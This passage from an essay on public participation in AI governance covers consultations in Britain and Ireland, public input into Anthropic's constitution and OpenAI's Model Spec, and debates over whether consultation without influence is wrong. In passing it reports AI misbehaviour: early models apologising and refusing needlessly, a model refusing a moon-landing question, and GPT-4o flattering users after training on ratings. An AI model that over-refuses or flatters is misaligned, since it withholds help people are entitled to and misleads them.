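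The government got more than 11,500 responses. In December 2025 it reported that 88% of those who answered through its online form wanted licences in all cases, and 3% wanted its own preferred option. In March 2026 it withdrew its proposal, saying it no longer had a preferred option. It did not adopt the option that most respondents supported, and left the law unchanged while it gathered more evidence.

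The retreat is good evidence that opponents had influence, because the government had published its preference before they started. How much of that influence came through the consultation is much less clear. The 88% does not measure public opinion, since creative organisations had urged their members to reply. The government would also have known about the opposition from the front pages alone, and the votes in the Lords delayed a bill it wanted for other reasons. Still, the consultation gave the campaign a specific proposal to attack and a deadline to organise around, and ministers had to publish the resulting figure themselves.

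British musicians had famous names, a trade press and friends in Parliament. People whom a benefits algorithm flags for investigation have none of these, so they could respond to the same consultation in the same proportions and have much less influence on the decision.

### Ireland: who gets an invitation

An organiser that picks who takes part in a consultation also decides which objections it will hear, whereas an open consultation lets uninvited people reply. Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, drew on 30 organisations for its AI strategy, but none of them represented workers, according to Kevin Callinan, the leader of the public service union Fórsa. *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Callinan made the complaint at a conference in October and said the union was not "in outright opposition to" AI.

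This is one side's account, and some of the 30 organisations may have sent people who work in hospitals. But while a nurse who attends as a clinical expert can explain that a program misreads patients' notes, a union representative can also ask what will happen to the staff who type those notes now, and can bring back the members' answer if the health service makes an offer. If nobody attends in that role, the strategy can reflect every suggestion received and still leave out jobs.

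The absence doesn't prove that the health service meant to exclude workers, or that inviting Fórsa would have changed the strategy. But it does limit what the consultation could have influenced. Environmental decisions reflected the views of whoever took part, and there is no obvious reason why a health service's decisions would be different.

### How to recognise consultation theatre

Organisers rarely admit that they had already made up their minds, so outsiders have to judge from what they can see, which is usually attendance figures. In *Beyond the Façade*, a polemical essay, the human rights lawyer van Geuns (2025) complains that organisers of consultations on AI count the stakeholders and forums but don't measure whether anything changed as a result. Attendance figures such as Toronto's 21,000 contributors and Ireland's 30 organisations would be the same even if the organisers had ignored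 every suggestion.

Timing is more informative, provided that one looks at prior commitments as well as dates. Toronto's first meetings took place years before anyone could have built anything, but after Waterfront Toronto had chosen its partner. A contract, purchase order or minister's announcement that predates the consultation is therefore a bad sign, and is often public. An early date is only mildly encouraging, because questions asked before any plan exists can be so general that the answers fit whatever the organiser does next.

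The options in a consultation are a better guide to what the organiser was prepared to hear than whether it stated a preference. Britain's consultation named a favourite, but it also let people choose to leave the law alone or make it stricter, so 88% of respondents were able to reject the government's plan using the form provided. If it had asked only how an opt-out should work, the same people would have suggested ways to improve the opt-out. Stating a preference can help, because people then know what the organiser would do if nobody objected. A consultation that offers no option to stop or do without the technology is much more suspicious.

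Invitations are easy to check against a list of the people who will bear any harm from the system, such as staff and patients for a hospital's AI system or claimants for a benefits algorithm. The check should also cover whoever advised the organiser beforehand, because a consultation open to everyone can still start from a draft that two or three companies helped to write.

The last sign is whether the organiser explains why it rejected proposals. As Font et al. point out, rejecting a proposal is not theatre in itself, since an authority may have sound reasons, but it should give them in public. American agencies explain their rejections more thoroughly than most governments do because courts can punish them if they don't. Many of the agencies' citations of comments lead to no change, and Love thinks they write these partly to defend a rule in court while keeping their freedom to decide.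 So a long list of replies shows that somebody read the comments, but not that the comments had a chance of changing the decision.

The content of a reply is a better sign than its length of whether a consultation could change the decision. An organiser could write "We noted concerns about rest periods" whatever it decided. If the hypothetical hospital tells its nurses that eleven hours between shifts would require twelve more staff, they can check that figure against the roster. They may find that it would take only four, and then the hospital has to answer again or change the software. An organiser that doesn't intend to change anything has good reason to avoid giving people a figure they can check. It also has reason to be vague about what they asked for, because people who can see that a government ignored its advisers tend to support the decision less.

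## Has public input changed what frontier AI models are told to do?

A model policy is a document that sets out how an AI company's models should behave. The best known are the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Both apply to frontier models, the most capable ones available. Unlike a government, which can write a comment on a bill into the law, a company that accepts a comment on its chatbot has to write it into the model policy and then train a model to follow it, which may not work.

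Both companies have asked members of the public what these documents should say and made small changes as a result. Released models that behave differently because of those changes are much harder to find. The best evidence that public input can change behaviour comes from a small model that Anthropic trained for research.

### From a written rule to a chatbot's answer

In 2023, Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI to train its chatbot to follow a list of written principles, called the constitution. Most of the principles took the form "Choose the response that is more X". A model wrote two responses to each prompt in a large collection, and another model, the grader, chose the response that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores responses, and then trained the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

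A principle can get lost at any of these steps. If none of the prompts involves disability, a principle about disabled users will rarely affect which response the grader picks. The balance of the training data also matters. In one Anthropic experiment, early models answered the prompt "hey" by apologising for their previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, which nobody had asked them to do. Training had rewarded harmless answers so heavily that the models became useless, and the researchers had to give the harmlessness data less weight.

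OpenAI trains its models differently but has similar problems. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the behaviour the company wants up to about three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

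A new sentence in a model policy is evidence about what the company intends. Finding out whether it changed the model requires testing the model with and without that sentence, and Anthropic ran roughly that test in 2023.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to steer technology, invited 1,002 American adults to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants used Polis, an online platform where people mark statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

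The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. But according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same project, people could take part only if they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people submitted many confused or off-topic statements. The filter probably improved the suggestions, but it excluded people who never talk about AI and might still be affected by it.

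The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and anything a constitution could not put into practice, which left 275 statements. To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, so this one would be excluded, even if the first group made up four fifths of participants and 88% of all participants therefore agreed with it.

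This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also keeps most of the real disagreements out of the constitution. One proposed statement told the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another told it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed, so the public constitution took no side between them. When a user asks about an issue like compulsory vaccination, the chatbot's answer therefore depends on the rest of its training.

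The researchers also matched the length of the public constitution to Anthropic's own, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too, because they knew their training method worked with a document of that size. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

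### What the public's principles did to a model

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept the rest of the training the same. Any difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions, which makes this a much better comparison than most consultations allow.

| Test | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
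|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the standard model about 53 times in 100, so even the largest difference in the table is small. The paper calls this difference barely statistically significant, while the blog post reports no significant difference. The paper also labels this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so there is some doubt about which model did better.

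The clearest difference was in social bias. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine areas tested, and the improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The models also handled some questions differently. For example, when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

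Asking a representative sample did not make the model's political answers more representative. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the public model matched every political group slightly less well than the standard model. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. That would be reasonable, since participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their views.

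The experiment shows that a constitution from the public can produce a working model that behaves somewhat differently, but not that the public's involvement was necessary. Anthropic's staff might have got the same reduction in bias by writing more about accessibility themselves. The researchers also had no direct test of how closely either model followed its constitution. Some of the public's principles may have had little effect because Anthropic reused its old collection of prompts, which it later called "likely a mistake".

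### One principle in Claude, and fifteen reviewers

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and said it had added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the company for taking only one. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were missing from Anthropic's constitution, the company adopted roughly 2% of those it could have added. The experiment doesn't show how that principle affected Claude 3, because the model that showed less bias was trained on the whole public constitution.

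Anthropic had presented the project as research, so it broke no promise by adopting so little. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", and the instructions said that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. This was accurate, since Anthropic did train one on the participants' rules, but a participant could easily have thought that the rules were for the Claude that customers use.

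Anthropic wrote its next constitution very differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers for feedback. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named reviewers, including a Catholic priest and a bishop. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy.

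These reviewers may have had more influence than the 1,002 Americans. They could comment on a draft, for example by pointing out that one passage contradicted another, whereas the Polis participants voted on single sentences without seeing how the sentences would fit together. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and they don't answer to any group that could replace them. An earlier version leaked before publication, so outsiders can see some of what changed, but not whether a bishop, a lawyer or an Anthropic employee was responsible.

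The new format also makes public input harder to trace. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal essay, explains that the 2026 constitution replaces a short list of principles with a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. Somebody can point to the line in a list that came from the public, but a concern for disabled users might influence several paragraphs of a long explanation or none. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement, says that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback, but people commenting on a finished text start from the company's framing.

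### OpenAI pays for experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results would not be binding. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied.

One of the winning projects, on which Procaccia also worked, asked 100 Americans how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. A program condensed their opinions into five statements, and 93 of the 100 said that these represented their views mostly or perfectly. This is an impressive result for the method, but it measures whether people recognised their views in a summary, not whether OpenAI acted on them.

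The grants mostly paid for methods of gathering public opinion, and several of the difficulties they uncovered would apply to any company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists frequent shifts in public opinion, bias in who takes part, and trouble combining opinions on polarising subjects. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "collective alignment" team to continue the work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, pilot studies with around 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the February 2025 update to the Model Spec.

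### The survey behind the September 2025 Model Spec

The company's largest exercise on the Spec followed that summer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

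OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If the company measured agreement by comparing responses in pairs, chance would have produced 50%, so 80% is high but not close to unanimous. The figure also depends on OpenAI's choice of prompts and on how its model interpreted the Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

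Researchers and a reasoning model separately looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements. The researchers noticed, for instance, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt.

OpenAI divides the proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already meant but the wording was unclear. It adopted some, deferred others and set others aside, and it named two notable areas among those it did not adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one adopted change and describes both areas.

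| What many participants wanted | What OpenAI did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | Clarification of a rule that already allowed it |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Set aside, because it could enable large-scale individual targeting | Change of principle |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had better safeguards | Already in line with OpenAI's intentions |

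In these cases, participants got OpenAI to clarify what it already permitted, but not to change its position on a point of principle. OpenAI's refusal may still be right. Participants judged each answer on its own, and a persuasive message that looks harmless when written for one voter can be harmful when somebody sends a different one to each of ten million. The people who would receive those messages also have an interest in the rule, along with the users who request them.

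The erotica decision shows how hard it is to detect users' influence on a company when both want the same thing. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, though the company later postponed this. The survey may have encouraged the plan, but OpenAI had other reasons to pursue it, including customers who would pay for it. OpenAI's reviewers also considered product changes that were already under way, so some adopted proposals may have been coming anyway, as the hospital's two planned updates were.

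OpenAI published the next Spec on 12 September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* attribute "several other improvements" to the survey but do not specify them. The larger changes in that update included a new top level of authority for rules that nobody can override, and principles for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or buying things. OpenAI added the principles because it had launched an agent. The release notes for three later updates, in October and December 2025 and August 2026, mention mental health, teenagers and other subjects, but no public survey.

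OpenAI says that proposals to change a rule are less likely to succeed the more authority the rule has. Participants therefore have the best chance of changing defaults, which users can often override by telling the chatbot what they want. Defaults still matter, because most people never adjust them. But a default that users can switch off is little help to someone who wants to stop a chatbot from doing something to other people.

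OpenAI has not shown that the survey changed how its models behave. In March 2026 it published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and newer models did better than older ones. These tests use a few examples for each part of the Spec and compare models that differ in many ways, so the improvement could have come entirely from better training. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected their views.

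### What happens to people who disagree with the majority

The survey also produced criteria for judging answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) started with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants had written some of these and only rated others. For each prompt, the researchers then shortlisted up to four popular criteria that did not contradict each other.

One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. The full list includes one criterion that the model should present both sides so users can decide for themselves, and another that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. On average, people who rated these criteria supported both. The short list keeps only the first. This is a sensible way to write instructions a model can follow, but readers of the short list alone would not know that anyone wanted a one-sided answer.

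The short lists of criteria predicted preferences to some extent. In a second study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The criteria predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, at about 75%, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, so they help measure a model's behaviour without committing the company to anything.

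*What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) argues that companies pursue a single well-behaved model on the basis of an "illusion of consensus", and that combining everyone's preferences into one score can erase minority views. Most statements in Anthropic's Polis votes had broad support, but they were mostly general rules, and it is easier to agree that an AI should be respectful than to agree on what a respectful answer about polygamy would be. When OpenAI asked about particular answers, it found that people disagreed over politics and sex. Neither result is wrong, but a company that wants to report consensus can get it by asking only general questions.

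### Meta's forum and Microsoft's draft

In October 2023, Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab designed the forum. Participants read briefing material, talked in small online groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most came to accept chatbots that resemble humans and ones that remember past conversations, as long as users know.

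Meta's participants had more time to think than OpenAI's, and they heard from people who disagreed with them. Surveys before and after the discussions measured only how the participants changed. Finding out whether Meta's chatbots changed would require the company's rules from before and after, which Meta did not publish.

Some of those rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages about what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters' questions thus had a more visible effect on the rules than the forum of 1,545 people, who would surely have objected too if Meta had shown them the passages.

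Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal that month, the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Outsiders will then be able to compare the two versions, but they will need Microsoft to explain which changes came from public input, since its own staff will also be revising the draft.

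### GPT-4o comes back

Unsolicited complaints from ChatGPT's users had a much quicker effect. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people liked the older model for its warmth. Users protested on social media, and some described losing a friend or a creative partner. Within about a day Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they did.

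The protest almost certainly caused the reversal, because OpenAI had already removed the old model and brought it back within days of the protest. Subscribers could cancel, which gave them some of the bargaining power that Hollywood's writers had when they went on strike. Their demand was also easy to meet, because the old model still existed and OpenAI only had to make it available again.

The reversal did not last. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes free users, it understates demand, because they could not choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

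OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped its successors, which gave users more ways to adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. This is plausible, and it would mean the protest had a longer effect on other models than on the one users wanted to save. But users had been asking for more control over ChatGPT's personality before the protest, and OpenAI was already working on it.

It is doubtful whether bringing GPT-4o back was good for the people who asked for it. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with nearly everything they said. The company later said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Those ratings are also public input, from far more people than any survey, and training on them made the model more pleasant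 but less honest. A company that simply does what its users reward may therefore end up with a worse product, particularly for people who are lonely or in a mental health crisis.

### Who is affected by a model that anyone can use for anything?

A hospital buying scheduling software can list the nurses it will affect, but an AI company can't list everyone affected by a foundation model, which other people adapt to many different tasks. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues point out that participatory methods depend on knowing the context, while companies design these models to work in any context. They conclude that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant to apply universally.

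One of OpenAI's survey prompts shows why. In it, an imaginary manager says women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The manager is the user, but the answer mainly affects women who apply for the job and will never see the conversation. Participants did take these women's interests into account, and the short list of criteria includes challenging the stereotype. A general survey can work well in a case like this because most people know what sex discrimination is.

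This kind of survey would work less well where the harm is unfamiliar. Suppose a tenant with a speech impairment calls a landlord's automated phone line to report a gas leak, and the model keeps misunderstanding. A random sample of 1,000 people might include a few with the same impairment, but OpenAI would learn about the problem from them only if it showed them a prompt about phone calls. No landlord had deployed the system when OpenAI trained the model, so nobody could have known to ask.

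Suresh and colleagues propose involving people closer to where organisations use the model. People in a field such as health care or journalism would agree on shared standards and tools, and those affected by a particular application would help decide how it works. This makes it possible to find the right people and spares every clinic from starting again. But a hospital can change only what the supplier allows. If the model's training makes it agree too readily with doctors, patients who take part locally may discover the problem without being able to fix it.

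### What companies did with participation

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed look at public participation inside AI companies, drew on interviews with 12 people who worked in commercial AI labs or studied participation. The interviewees generally believed that involving the public led to more beneficial AI. But it cost a lot, individual teams organised it in isolation, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. Participants had no power over the labs' decisions, and their input had little lasting effect on the labs.

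Those interviews describe the industry before most of the exercises in this section. Companies have since become more open in some ways. OpenAI published its survey data and the proposals it rejected, and Anthropic published a list of its own mistakes. But the companies still make the final decisions. According to OpenAI's 2026 account of the Model Spec, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Updates respond to public feedback, but also to problems that staff discover, new safety policies and new products.

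According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, large companies have clearly explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. Few of the AI developers surveyed by Kallina and colleagues had involved the general public, which suggests that the rest of the industry does even less. The training method has worked with a public constitution at least once, so companies have less reason than they did in 2023 to call their methods experimental.

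Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest companies than for the small teams Groves and colleagues heard about. OpenAI's ten grants totaled $1 million. Lack of technical skill may be the harder obstacle. Anthropic's researchers doubted they could have trained their models without close help from the people who invented the method. A community group that wrote its own constitution therefore could not have trained a model on it without similar help.

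### Release, safety thresholds and pace

Most of these exercises were about what a chatbot should say. Companies also decide which dangers to test for, how dangerous a model may be before they hold it back, and how quickly to build the next one. These decisions can affect people who never use a chatbot, for instance if a model helps someone attack a power grid.

| Decision | Company exercise that asked the public |
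|---|---|
| Tone, content and refusals | Anthropic's in 2023, Meta's in 2023 and OpenAI's in 2025 |
| Which risks matter most when testing a model | OpenAI's pilot in June 2023 |
| How much risk is too much to release a model | None of those described here |
| When to release or retire a model | None, although users temporarily reversed GPT-4o's removal |
| How fast to develop more capable models | None of those described here |

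The 2023 pilot came closest to release decisions. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Andresen (2023) describes how OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to rank their concerns about AI. The results were supposed to inform the company's tests and its criteria for releasing models. Andresen wrote while the project was still under way, so the article covers only how the results were meant to be used. To show that the public had influence, OpenAI would have to name a test it added or a release it delayed because of what they said.

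The design of the other exercises made it hard to raise such matters. In Anthropic's exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project removed a suggestion that people with criminal records should not have access to AI. It was probably a bad suggestion, but it was about who should be able to use the technology, so it could not be turned into an instruction for choosing between two responses. OpenAI's participants ranked four answers to each prompt, so anyone who thought the company should wait a year before releasing the model could say so only in the comments, where it would not have counted as a proposal for the Spec.

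*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should supply data about preferences and also have a say over AI systems' objectives, infrastructure and design. The usual objection is that these questions are too technical. Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, partly agrees. She told OpenAI's audience that you can't ask ordinary people to design evaluations for models. Her colleague Saffron Huang added that the public's worries should count, while experts know what can be tested.

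That division of labour works for choosing tests, but it doesn't settle who should set the threshold. Experts can estimate, for example, that a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack from 2% to 3%. Whether the model's benefits justify the extra risk is a value judgment, much like Amsterdam's choice of which wrongful investigations to equalise. OpenAI's survey about the Model Spec did not cover its rules on dangerous capabilities, which are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Under that framework, the company's leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal safety group.

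## Is it wrong to win acceptance without changing the system?

Several of the consultations described so far changed little or nothing, but people often felt better about the result. A hospital that knows this could hold listening sessions about its scheduling tool just to calm the nurses. That sounds like manipulation, but one can reasonably argue that listening to people is worthwhile even if the tool stays the same.

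### Is a hearing worth having if nothing changes?

Wielinga and Buijsman argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) that it is wrong to win acceptance without changing the system. They object to justifying participation purely by its results, because an organisation could then drop it whenever its experts would do just as well alone. In their view, people who control a system that shapes others' lives should treat those others as equals, which includes hearing them out. They draw on research about courts, where a judge who listens to defendants shows them that they still count as members of the community, while one who plainly doesn't care can damage their self-respect.

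The student experiment found that people rate a process as fairer when they have a voice in it. This can't establish that anyone has a right to a hearing, since flattery makes people feel better too. The argument about equality is stronger, but it demands more of the organiser. Wielinga and Buijsman say that decision-makers must be willing to consider people's needs and must show that they are. A manager who has ruled out every possible change before the meeting fails this test, even if they listen patiently. A hospital that has already bought its tool could still pass if it were willing to change something else, such as what managers do with the records.

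A system may also stay unchanged because its design was right. Wielinga and Buijsman describe another study by Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and override it, even though 80% of the groups left the division as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. People may have valued the discussion, or they may have found out for themselves that no other division was better. Either way, their participation was not a sham, because the groups could have changed the result.

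A hospital could make the same point by saying in advance what result would stop it from buying the tool. For example, it could promise not to buy if the tool leaves too little rest between shifts in more than 5 of the nurses' 50 hardest rosters. If that happens in only 2, the nurses have changed nothing, but they have run a test that the tool could have failed.

### The same rule, with and without a vote

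Another argument for seeking acceptance is that a good system fails if people won't cooperate with it. A scheduling tool can share out Sundays fairly only if nurses enter their real availability. If most of them expect their colleagues to overstate how often they can't work, they will do the same, and everyone gets a worse roster.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether voting for a rule makes people cooperate more. They put 276 American undergraduates into groups of four to play a game in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other player got 10. Defecting earned more points whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only about 7% of players cooperated.

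The students then voted on a rule that cut a lone defector's reward from 60 points to 48. Cooperating then paid slightly more than defecting if your partner cooperated (50 points versus 48), but much less if your partner defected (10 versus 40), so it made sense to cooperate only if you were at least about 94% sure that your partner would. The rule could make everybody better off, but only if people trusted one another to cooperate in response.

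People who vote for such a rule may be more cooperative to begin with, so comparing groups that adopted it with groups that had it imposed on them would be misleading. To avoid this, the computer randomly counted or ignored the result after each group voted. If it ignored the result, it randomly imposed the rule or left it out. All the students learned whether the rule applied and whether their group or the computer had decided. The researchers could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. That difference depended on chance and on other people's votes, not on how cooperative the students themselves were.

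The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round under the new rule.

| | The group's vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for the rule | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

When votes counted, cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher in groups that adopted the rule than in groups that rejected it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to the rule itself, 14 to the group's choosing it, and 4 to the larger share of supporters in groups that adopted it.

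A successful vote might increase cooperation by showing members that others support the rule, which makes cooperating look safer. The researchers tested this with another 148 students. Some learned that at least two people in their group had voted for the rule, but that the computer had imposed it. Of the supporters who learned this, 62.5% cooperated, still well below 82%. Learning of others' support therefore seems to explain about a fifth of the gap. A review by Dal Bó describes other experiments in which democracy affected people's behaviour as well as their choice of rules.

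This is good evidence that the way an organisation adopts a system can affect how well it works, but it gives little support to consultation without influence, because every student voted, including those whose votes the computer ignored. Voting alone was not enough to raise cooperation to 82%. The experiment had no group that never voted, so part of the gap may come from annoyance at being overruled. An employer who wants this benefit has to let staff decide or deceive them into thinking they did.

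The vote also didn't make people who had opposed the rule more cooperative at first. They cooperated more in some later rounds, partly because their partners were more cooperative. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results may apply to villages and workplaces but are unsure about whole nations. The results probably apply to a hospital ward, but not to a survey about a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

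### What people can lose by being won over

Someone who agrees to an operation because the surgeon hid a serious risk has not given informed consent, even if the operation succeeds. Nurses are in a similar position if they accept a tool because the hospital lied to them that their requests had shaped it. The hospital can't defend itself by saying that the tool is good for them, because the surgeon could say the same about the operation. It has a better defense if the nurses would have accepted the tool anyway, because then its lie did not win their agreement.

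Telling people the truth about a system isn't enough to turn their acceptance into consent, because consent requires a real chance to refuse. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) point out in *Beyond Participatory AI*, people who take part in designing AI systems often can't reject them altogether. A benefit claimant with no other income can fully understand an algorithm and think it reasonable without having consented to it in the way a patient consents to surgery.

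Calming people down can also hide faults. Suppose the scheduling tool gives nurses too little rest in 10 of 500 shifts a week, and they report 8 of these mistakes. After friendly meetings, they become more patient and report only 3. Complaints have fallen by more than 60%, so the manager thinks the tool has improved, but it still makes 10 mistakes a week. Meetings could instead increase reporting if nurses learn there whom to tell about a problem. People may also object to a tool that works well, because they fear for their jobs. It is a good idea for the manager to check the rosters directly for mistakes, whether or not anyone is complaining.

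A weak forum may also replace a stronger one. *Power to the People?* (2022), which supports participation in AI, says that exercises run by private organisations "cannot stand in for democratic politics" and should not try to. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that a speaker asked whether a process can ever oversee the organisation that commissioned it, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

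American labour history gives good reason to worry about employers winning acceptance without changing the system. In the 1920s and early 1930s, many employers set up their own employee committees, partly to keep independent unions out. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 banned employers from dominating or funding organisations that deal with them on workers' behalf over matters such as pay and hours.

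Finally, the organiser benefits from participants' work. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss how people from marginalised groups who join a committee on an AI system may do more for the system's owner than for the people they represent, because the owner can now introduce it smoothly and profitably. Paying them helps, and would make the work no more exploitative than other paid work. But payment doesn't give them influence, and it doesn't help those too ill to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that an agency may need to find other ways to learn the needs of people on unemployment benefits who cannot work.

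### The case against more participation

The philosopher Himmelreich argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) that broader and deeper public participation is mostly the wrong remedy. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his argument, participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. A system could need public legitimation if it coerced people, pervasively affected their lives or drew them into a scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds nothing new in any of these respects. For example, a benefits office can investigate claimants with or without an algorithm, and it already answers to elected politicians.

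Himmelreich also thinks participation creates its own injustices. The people most harmed by an algorithm often lack the time, money and contacts to take part, so participants may mainly be people with time to spare. They can also overlook moral problems. He would rather make the existing administration more democratic than add a separate process.

Some of the evidence supports him. The people who ate the food in Pittsburgh had no direct part in designing the algorithm that distributed it. In Amsterdam, an elected politician stopped Smart Check after the Participation Council had failed to.

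But Amsterdam's elected councillors heard about the project very late, so existing institutions had hardly supervised it. Wielinga and Buijsman think this problem is general, because civil servants often develop such systems without a policy decision by any elected official. Himmelreich could answer that telling councillors sooner would be a better reform than enlarging the Participation Council. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* raises another difficulty with relying on existing institutions: AI influences the democratic processes that are supposed to control it.

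Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because it is now so much a part of medicine, finance and the courts that nobody can opt out of it. This stretches the word "coerce" too far, since nobody can opt out of spreadsheets either, and few people want a public vote on how those work. Their better reply is that an algorithm's effects depend partly on its developers' choices, such as how to define fairness, so we can't blame all of its effects on the institution that uses it. That is a reason to have an accountable person or body make those choices, though it doesn't have to be a public forum.

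*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes spending more on participation where a system carries more risk, and comparing that expense with the cost of a harmful system. The comparison favours participation only if participation would have prevented the harm, which is in doubt. The paper has a good answer to the objection that ordinary people lack expertise. Residents would decide on a system's objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and experts would work within those decisions. The paper acknowledges that organised interests may take control of a forum.

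The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't want everybody involved in everything, and would settle for representative groups with real power. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares its aims but favours indirect democratic oversight, because taking part would be a heavy burden on citizens.

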